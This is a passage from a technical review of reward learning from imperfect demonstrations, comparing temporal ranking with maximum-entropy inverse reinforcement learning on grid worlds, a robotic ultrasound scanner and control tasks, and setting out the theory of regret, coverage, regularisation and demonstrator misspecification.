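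T-REX did better than maximum entropy here, whereas maximum entropy did far better in the grid world. Length was again a poor label, because some demonstrations reached excellent images after a long search, while others stopped at passable ones after a short search.

The human ordering is less reliable than the total of 5,000 judgments might suggest, because each image appeared in only about two comparisons. An image's place in the ordering therefore depends heavily on the model's assumption that similar images have similar quality. Temporal ranking builds on the same model, which may have given it a small advantage.

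Burke and colleagues also tested temporal ranking with parts removed. Without the autoencoder, which helps similar images share scores, the learned reward just rose over time and did about as well as the time-linear model. The maximum-entropy, T-REX and image-similarity baselines used autoencoder features, but Burke and colleagues don't list any for the time-linear model. That model's lower score on ultrasound may therefore come partly from its image features. The grid world is better evidence that ranking outperforms time labels, because both methods used the same coordinates there.

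### Scanning with the robot

Only temporal ranking and maximum entropy went on to control the robot. Both used the same image features and the same search method, Bayesian optimisation, in a region of 50 by 50 by 30 millimetres. The robot estimates the reward at every position from the images it has scored so far, then moves to the position where

estimated reward + standard deviation of the estimate

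is highest. At first the uncertain positions win, so the robot explores. As its estimates become more certain, it settles on the best view. An earlier version of Burke and colleagues' paper describes these settings as relatively conservative, so that the robot would explore the whole region before settling.

The researchers ran 15 trials of each method, alternating between the two, and replaced the gel after the first ten. A trial lasted about five minutes and ended when the robot settled or after 350 images. The final images had an average rating of 0.254 ± 0.079 with temporal ranking and 0.119 ± 0.198 with maximum entropy. Temporal ranking consistently found the target, while maximum entropy missed it more often. When maximum entropy did find the target, the view tended to be off-centre and to show only a small part of it.

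If the spreads are standard deviations over the 15 trials, the difference of 0.135 is about two and a half times its standard error. This is reasonable evidence of an advantage, though weaker than the evidence from the grid world. The ratings come from pairwise comparisons and have no natural zero, so a rating of 0.254 does not mean the images were twice as good.

During the scans, the rewards from temporal ranking varied while the robot explored and became stable once it settled, whereas those from maximum entropy stayed noisy throughout. The maximum-entropy model gave similar images different rewards, so the search had no consistent peak to find. Even the better scans were noisier than a person's, partly because the robot could not spread the gel evenly and the researchers fixed settings such as contrast and depth, which a human operator would adjust.

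### Why maximum entropy did badly

Burke and colleagues give two explanations for the ultrasound result. The first is that temporal ranking had more training data. It learned from 50,000 pairs of images, while maximum entropy treated each of the ten demonstrations as a single data point. The second is that maximum entropy is biased towards frequent images, which here include the views operators pass through while searching.

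The first explanation, a shortage of data, is weaker than it looks. All 50,000 pairs came from ten recordings, and most of the pairs repeat information. If frame 10 comes before frame 20, and frame 20 before frame 30, then comparing frames 10 and 30 adds nothing new about the order. The time-linear model also had a label for every frame, and its reward was still worse. A shortage of data can't explain the grid-world results either, where maximum entropy did as well as temporal ranking with five direct demonstrations but much worse with five exploratory ones. The frequency explanation fits that pattern well.

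With images, both explanations are plausible, and there is a third. The full maximum-entropy method recomputes a policy after each change to the reward, which can correct an early bias towards frequent states. For the ultrasound tests, Burke and colleagues fitted every reward directly, without searching for a policy. This does not affect temporal ranking, which never needs a policy, but it may have left the bias in the maximum-entropy reward uncorrected. The ultrasound result is therefore better evidence against this simplified version than against maximum entropy in general.

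### Control tasks

The grid world and the ultrasound scan both suit temporal ranking, because the demonstrator ends up somewhere better than where they started. Burke and colleagues also tried five standard control tasks, some of which have no end point. A trained agent gave 100 demonstrations of each. They fitted the neural-network version of temporal ranking, then trained a new agent on the learned reward for 500,000 steps. They compared this method with two adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL. The table gives the average true return, where higher is better.

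| Task | Demonstrator | Temporal ranking | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (balance a pole) | −150 | −189 | −315 | −948 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −74 | −82 | −293 | −78 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 3,437 | 183 | 3,416 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged running) | 1,194 | 131 | 1,220 | 1,000 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 801 | −1,559 | 886 | −15 |

Temporal ranking did well on Pendulum and Acrobot, where the agent has to reach a particular position. AIRL was slightly ahead on Acrobot, although Burke and colleagues describe temporal ranking as the best method on both. AIRL's lead was small compared with the spread between episodes, which was about 20 points for each method.

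On the other three tasks, temporal ranking failed and GAIL matched or slightly beat the demonstrator. Time gives no useful ordering of the positions in a steady gait. Comparing how often positions are visited works well, because the positions a good runner visits often are the ones that matter. Favoring frequently visited positions hurt maximum entropy in the exploratory tests, but it is an advantage here.

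These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they show what each method can achieve but not how reliably. AIRL did well on Acrobot and HalfCheetah but very poorly on Hopper, and none of the three methods worked on all five tasks.

Temporal ranking can work even without a fixed goal. From 20 demonstrations of the Atari game Breakout, it produced a reward from which a new agent learned to play reasonably well. Breakout has no target position, but bricks disappear as the game continues, so late images look different from early ones. Burke and colleagues interpret the learned reward as a measure of how long the player has survived. This works because surviving longer usually means scoring more.

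### Later comparisons

The closest thing to a replication is the grid-world test by Jiang and colleagues in 2023, but it is not independent because Burke co-wrote the paper. The demonstrators were partly trained agents that took inefficient routes, rather than agents searching for an unknown target. Maximum entropy reached the single target cell in 9.3 per cent of trials and the line of target cells in 3.2 per cent, while temporal ranking reached them in nearly half and a third of trials respectively. These results support the order that Burke and colleagues found, but with a different kind of imperfect demonstration.

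Temporal ranking can also be imprecise. The reward it learned was highest close to the single target, not on it, and a trial succeeded only if the agent stopped on the target within 100 steps. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the bias from ranking only within recordings, which is worst when the recordings vary widely in length. They expect both methods to improve with more demonstrations, but not enough to recover a line of targets.

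Apart from the TW-CRL tests, comparisons from 2025 and 2026 have mostly addressed other questions. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a network on the signed time difference between two frames and compares the resulting reward with other time-based rewards, including Rank2Reward. Policies trained with it did better on nine tasks than policies trained on the environment's own detailed reward. All the learned rewards in this test were paired with a true success signal, so the experiment measures how well they guide an agent that, unlike a robot searching for a tumour, is told when it has finished.

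*TimeRewarder* also checks whether scores rise steadily through expert demonstrations, including ones held out of training. The test is reasonable for direct demonstrations, but it would penalize a correct reward on exploratory demonstrations, where the score should fall whenever the target leaves the view.

The 2026 survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* treats time order and comparisons as two sources of the same kind of supervision. The benchmark by Liang, Lin and colleagues tests several such designs, including Robo-Dopamine, on the same robot videos. Robo-Dopamine compares two views and predicts whether the second is closer to the goal. It gave a negative score when a robot knocked over a shelf, but it recognised fewer than half of all the cases in which a robot lost progress, so learning from comparisons does not by itself ensure that a reward falls when a robot moves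 further from its goal.

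## When the learned reward leads to an optimal policy

A policy can be optimal for the learned reward and do badly under the true one. A policy can also outperform the demonstrator without being optimal for either reward. Suppose an operator takes the delivery robot through the corridor on four of every five trips and through the yard on the other, for an average return of 0.8.

- If the learned reward gives a bonus for mud, the best policy for it always takes the yard and returns 0.4, half as much as the operator.
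- If the learned penalty for mud is 500 instead of 0.5, the best policy always takes the corridor. This is also optimal under the true reward, although the penalty is a thousand times too large.
- If training stops early and the robot takes the corridor on nine trips in ten, it returns 0.85. This beats the operator but isn't optimal under either reward.

In Burke and colleagues' grid worlds, every policy was optimal for its learned reward, but the maximum-entropy policies lost about two-thirds of their true return when the demonstrations were exploratory.

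Regret splits into parts that show where the trouble comes from. Let J be the expected return under the true reward and Ĵ the expected return under the learned one, on the same scale. Let π\* be the truly best policy and π̂ the trained one. Then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative if π̂ is optimal for the learned reward. The other two measure how much the learned reward undervalues the best policy and overvalues the trained one. Neither of these two involves the demonstrator's behaviour, although most of the data describe it. Beating the demonstrator is easier than being optimal because the trained policy's regret only has to be smaller than the demonstrator's, and D-REX's condition relies on this.

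### Fitting a noisy policy and then maximising

The maximum-entropy model assumes a partly random demonstrator, but its users often maximise the fitted reward outright, which gives a policy with no randomness.

Maximising the learned reward makes sense if the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that with unlimited data, a correct maximum-causal-entropy or Boltzmann model yields a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. In that case, the demonstrator's randomness was error, and maximising the reward removes it. If the recorded trips use the yard 10 per cent of the time, the fitted noisy policy does too, but the policy that maximises the reward never does.

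Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the noisy policy but not the maximising one, which can do worse than the demonstrators. Suppose six operators in ten search the left wing of a building first out of habit, although the true reward for starting with the right wing is higher by 1. The learned reward is higher for the left wing by ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The noisy policy goes left 60 per cent of the time and loses 0.6 per trip on average, just as the operators do. The maximising policy always goes left and loses 1 per trip.

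### Low error in the data, high regret

Suppose 1,000 recorded trips include one through the yard, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for entering the yard instead of −0.5. Its average error is 5.5/1,000, or 0.0055 per trip. But the best policy for this reward goes through the yard every time, and its regret is 0.5, the largest possible with these two routes. Making the yard rarer in the data would make the average error as small as we like without reducing the regret.

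Low error in the learned reward is enough for an optimal policy when the data cover every option well. If each route makes up at least a share p of the recorded trips, an average error of e means an error of at most e/p on any one route, so the regret is at most 2e/p. With e at 0.0055 and p at a quarter, the limit is 0.044. The wrong route has a regret of 0.5, so the robot must choose the right one. With p at one in a thousand, the limit is 11, which is too high to rule out the wrong route. More data therefore helps if e falls while p stays the same. In longer tasks, the same argument applies to the share of visits to each state and action.

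Average error can also be too strict, because it includes errors that don't change any decision. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study tasks with a single choice, such as picking an answer to a prompt. If the learned reward is 100 too high for every answer to a prompt, the best answer stays the same. They therefore subtract each prompt's average from the reward before measuring the error, and show that the remaining error limits regret when coverage is adequate.

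When people supply numerical ratings, a learner can fit the ratings directly or fit the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same prompt. Taking differences cancels anything that affects all the answers equally, such as raters marking hard questions down. Lee and colleagues prove that, when the learner picks from a finite list of reward functions, fitting differences removes a term from the error bound that more data wouldn't remove. When the reward is linear in features, neither method is always better. Fitting differences can make the weights harder to estimate, and it removes little bias if the prompts have little effect on the ratings.

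Like low average error, high accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared policies trained on rewards learned from preferences with policies trained on the true reward. In one task, a simulated arm had to reach a target. The learned reward ranked folding the arm below reaching the target, and its accuracy on similarly varied pairs was 96.6 per cent. Yet it gave a very high reward to a trajectory in which the arm folded and then spun. Policies trained on the learned reward did very badly under the true reward, and even some rewards with more than 99 per cent accuracy failed to produce good policies.

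### Options that the data rarely compare

A bad option that appears in only one comparison can also rank first by chance. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. People compare A with B many times, but A with C only once. Under the logistic model, C wins that comparison 27 per cent of the time. The fitted model then ranks C above A, and a policy that maximises the learned reward loses 1 unit of true reward. The expected regret is at least 0.27 however many times people compare A with B, although the single comparison with C barely affects the average training loss.

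*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that this problem can persist even when the true reward is linear in known features. With n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights, measured on the kinds of comparison in the data, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But in some problems, the policy that picks the option with the highest learned reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n.

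Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers an option's score according to how uncertain it is. In the example, C's score drops far more than A's because C appears in only one comparison, so A wins. With pessimism and suitable coverage, the regret also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Coverage is still necessary because pessimism doesn't help select a good option that the data barely cover. If C were the best answer, the policy would still choose A.

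Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to tasks with several steps and to maximum-entropy IRL, which in effect treats a demonstration as the trajectory chosen over all the others. Their method is harder to apply to neural networks because, as *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out, the proof requires rewards within fixed limits, which a network's output may exceed.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

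Coverage gets worse during training because optimisation moves the policy towards whatever the learned reward scores highly. A common form of regularisation penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the resulting policy an exponential tilting of the starting policy. The tilting multiplies each option's starting probability by exp(reward/α), and a larger α keeps the policy closer to the starting policy.

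For example, the starting policy goes through the yard once in 1,000 trips, and the faulty learned reward is 5 higher for the yard than for the corridor.

| α | Share of trips through the yard | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.89 |

Tilting can multiply an option's probability by at most exp(range/α), where the range is the difference between the highest and lowest learned returns. When α is 2, this factor is about 12, so the average error can grow from 0.0055 to at most 0.067. When α is 0.5, the factor is about 22,000, so the limit is too high to be useful.

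Regularisation keeps the learned policy close to the starting policy, even when the starting policy is poor. Suppose the starting policy takes the corridor only once in 1,000 trips and the learned reward is exactly right. With α at 2, the robot still takes the yard on more than 99 per cent of trips. Getting it to use the corridor half the time would require an α of about 0.07. An α that low would barely limit the effect of the faulty reward in the earlier case, so no single value works well in both cases.

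Another response is to correct the reward as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during policy training and gives more weight to old examples that the policy has become more likely to produce, so an answer that is now ten times as likely gets ten times the weight. Retraining at intervals clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires knowing how likely the starting policy was to produce each example. Reweighting also can't supply information about answers missing from the data, whereas the 2017 clip-comparison method gets it by asking people about new behaviour.

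### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

In the cases discussed so far, there was too little data or it came from the wrong places. The learned reward can also be wrong with unlimited data if the demonstrator doesn't behave as the model assumes. In their first paper on the subject, Skalse and Abate worked out which of these mismatches are harmless.

| Assumed model | Mismatches that leave the best policy correct | Mismatches that leave the ordering of all policies correct |
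|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong reliability β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple rule, but a wrong amount of randomness is harmless | Wrong amount of randomness only |

The Boltzmann model tolerates the widest range of demonstrator behaviour. Any set of positive action probabilities fits some set of action values, and the most frequent action always gets the highest value. Suppose the better of two actions has a true advantage of 1 in each of two states, but the demonstrator takes it 90 per cent of the time in one state and 60 per cent in the other. The fitted advantages are 2.2 and 0.4. The model still identifies the best action in both states, so the resulting policy is optimal. But because the fitted advantages differ when the true ones are equal, a robot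 that had to trade a mistake in one state against a mistake in the other would weigh them incorrectly.

Demonstrators who are searching for a target often violate even this weak condition. Someone exploring an empty part of a building may mostly take actions that lead away from the target, and the fitted model then assigns those actions the highest values.

The maximum-entropy model can learn the wrong reward from a demonstrator who meets the condition, because it favours actions that keep many options open. Suppose the left door leads to a single route and the right door leads to a hall with ten equally good routes. A person goes right on 80 per cent of trips. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each route on the right is better than the left route by ln 4, or about 1.4.

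In the maximum-entropy model, ten equal routes add ln 10, or 2.3, to the attraction of the hall. This is more than enough to explain how often the person goes right, so the fit gives the routes on the right a reward 0.9 lower than the left. The fitted noisy policy still goes right 80 per cent of the time, exactly as the person does, but the policy that maximises the fitted reward always goes left and loses 1.4 on every trip.

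### Small errors with large effects

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate required the learned reward to be exactly equivalent to the true one, and proved that a wrong discount factor or transition rule breaks this equivalence. Their 2024 sequel shows that even a nearly correct discount factor or transition rule does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, as they had expected it would.

Suppose the true discount factor is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91. Suppose we also start with a reward that explains the robot's behaviour, subtract 91 for entering the corridor, and add 100 for moving from the corridor to the dock. With a discount factor of 0.91, these changes cancel, so the learner can't distinguish the two rewards. With 0.90, they lower the corridor's return by 1. That return was only 0.5 higher than the yard's, so the robot now takes the yard. If the assumed factor were closer to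 the true one, larger changes would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a STARC distance that runs from 0, for rewards that order all policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that order them in opposite ways. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5 if actions affect what happens next. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a learned reward at this distance may be no more informative than an arbitrary one.

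Errors in the transition rule have the same effect. Skalse and Abate describe a grid whose floor may be slippery. On the slippery floor, an agent trying to move right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If both rewards have their signs reversed for leftward moves, they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor, so a learner that assumes such a floor can't tell them apart. But if moves actually go straight, the two rewards are opposites, and the learner may conclude that a person who likes going right likes going left.

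The 2024 paper also considers small changes in the observed behaviour, which can come from sampling alone. Suppose a demonstrator takes one action 50.1 per cent of the time and another 49.9 per cent. A finite sample can easily reverse which action appears more often, and the fitted reward then ranks the policies in the opposite order. If β is 1, the true gap is only 0.004 and the mistake does almost no harm. If the demonstrator was very careless about something important, β is much lower and the same mistake could do serious harm. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make the rewards large without changing the behaviour.

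These results are worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. A learner that favors small rewards would never choose the reward with values −91 and 100. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the allowed rewards for this reason, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. The results show that IRL can't guarantee a good reward when its assumptions are slightly wrong, but they don't measure how often it fails in practice.

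The problem also appears in experiments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites simulations by Chan and colleagues (2021) of several biases from behavioural psychology. Wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the reward, and the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. The same review cites evidence that people are often sensitive to risk and don't discount the future at a constant rate, although most IRL methods assume a constant rate.

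It is hard to learn the behavioural model from the same data as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations doesn't separate what people want from how they choose. For example, a person who maximises a reward and one who minimises its negative behave identically, and the two explanations are about equally simple.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

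*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the noise model with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls below the best possible return. The feasible set contains every reward function under which all demonstrators are within their limits. Adding a demonstrator shrinks this set exactly when at least one reward function in it would put the new demonstrator further below the best return than its limit allows.

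The paper measures a recovered reward's error as the gap, under that reward, between the best possible return and the return of the policy that is optimal under the true reward. This differs from the regret of a policy trained on the recovered reward. For example, if the recovered reward is the same for every action, the error is zero, but training on it could produce any policy. The method therefore also selects, from the remaining rewards, one that maximizes the gap in return between the average demonstrator and a poor baseline policy.

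Two theorems bound the error for every reward in the set. One applies when the demonstrators, or some weighted mixture of them, behave much like the best policy. The error is then at most the total difference between the mixture's visit shares and the best policy's, plus the mixture's average limit. If the visit shares differ by 0.10 in total and the average limit is 0.05, the error is at most 0.15.

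The other theorem doesn't need a nearly optimal demonstrator. Write L(r, π) for the amount by which policy π falls short of the best return under reward r. Let r be a reward to rule out and r′ a reward under which π\* is optimal. For demonstrator k,

L(r, πₖ) = L(r, π\*) + [increase in π\*'s lead over πₖ from r′ to r] + L(r′, πₖ).

Suppose the demonstrator's limit is 0.10 and it falls short by 0.09 under r′. If the best policy under r′ falls short by 0.03 under r, and its lead over the demonstrator is larger under r than under r′, then the demonstrator falls short by more than 0.12 under r. This exceeds the limit, so r is ruled out. If the demonstrators rule out every reward with an error above δ in this way, the error is at most δ. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough, but their limits have to be nearly tight, because the same demonstrator would rule out very little with a limit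 of 0.5.

### Where maximum entropy and ranking can fail

The paper also proves that the error of the maximum-entropy and ranking methods can stay constant even on data that make the first theorem's bound arbitrarily small. Both proofs use a problem with a single choice between a few actions.

In the maximum-entropy case, one demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions and several others always take the worse one. With two poor demonstrators, a good one who is right 99 per cent of the time, and β at 1 for everyone, the fitted reward is 0.7 higher for the worse action. A limit of 0.01 on the good demonstrator would allow an error of only about 0.01. Lowering the poor demonstrators' β only raises the number needed to outweigh the good one. The proof fixes each β in advance, so it doesn't cover methods that estimate reliability along with the reward.

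The ranking case has three actions, whose rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1. One demonstrator always takes the best action, A. Two take B almost every time, and a fourth always takes C. The data rank the first three demonstrators above the fourth but don't rank those three against each other. Two of the three comparisons favour B, so the fit gives all the reward to B and none to A.

This example includes an optimal demonstrator, and the failure depends on which comparisons are missing. If the data also included rankings of the optimal demonstrator above the two who take B, the same fit would give all the reward to A. The proof shows that ranking can fail when the rankings are incomplete, but not that it usually fails.

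### Portals and tool calls

The main experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that carry an agent from one cell to another. The best policy takes the right action at every portal, but a demonstrator may know only some of them. In one version, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, up to an optimal demonstrator who knows all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal, and no two know the same one. The table gives the average error over 20 random maps.

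| Knowledge of portals | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increases with each demonstrator | Limits on suboptimality | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increases with each demonstrator | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Limits on suboptimality | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The version in which each demonstrator knows one portal is more interesting because no demonstrator is close to optimal. At each portal, one demonstrator knows what to do and the other 19 ignore it. The maximum-entropy fit matches the majority's behavior, so adding demonstrators hardly helps. Using limits lets the method combine what each demonstrator knows.

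A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the learned score ranked a perfect answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The average win rate was 0.702 with limits and 0.323 with maximum entropy, compared with 0.5 for an uninformative score. With limits, the win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five.

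The tool-use comparison favours the new method because of the baseline that method uses. The baseline answers have "unknown" in place of every tool, which is the mistake the demonstrators make. Maximising the demonstrators' lead over this baseline therefore lowers the score of "unknown", an advantage the maximum-entropy method did not have. Neither experiment trained a policy on the learned reward and measured its true return, so neither shows how well a robot or a language model trained that way would act.

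The researchers also left out the ranking baseline because it did worse than both methods on the grid, though the paper gives no figures for the difference. Ranking also needs a strict order among demonstrators, which their data didn't provide. This is a real limitation, since demonstrators with different specialities may have no such order.

The new method also needs extra information, an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Setting a limit too low can exclude the true reward, while setting it too high leaves in rewards that favour the wrong policy. Checking a limit directly would require the true reward, so when the limits are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching performance on validation data.
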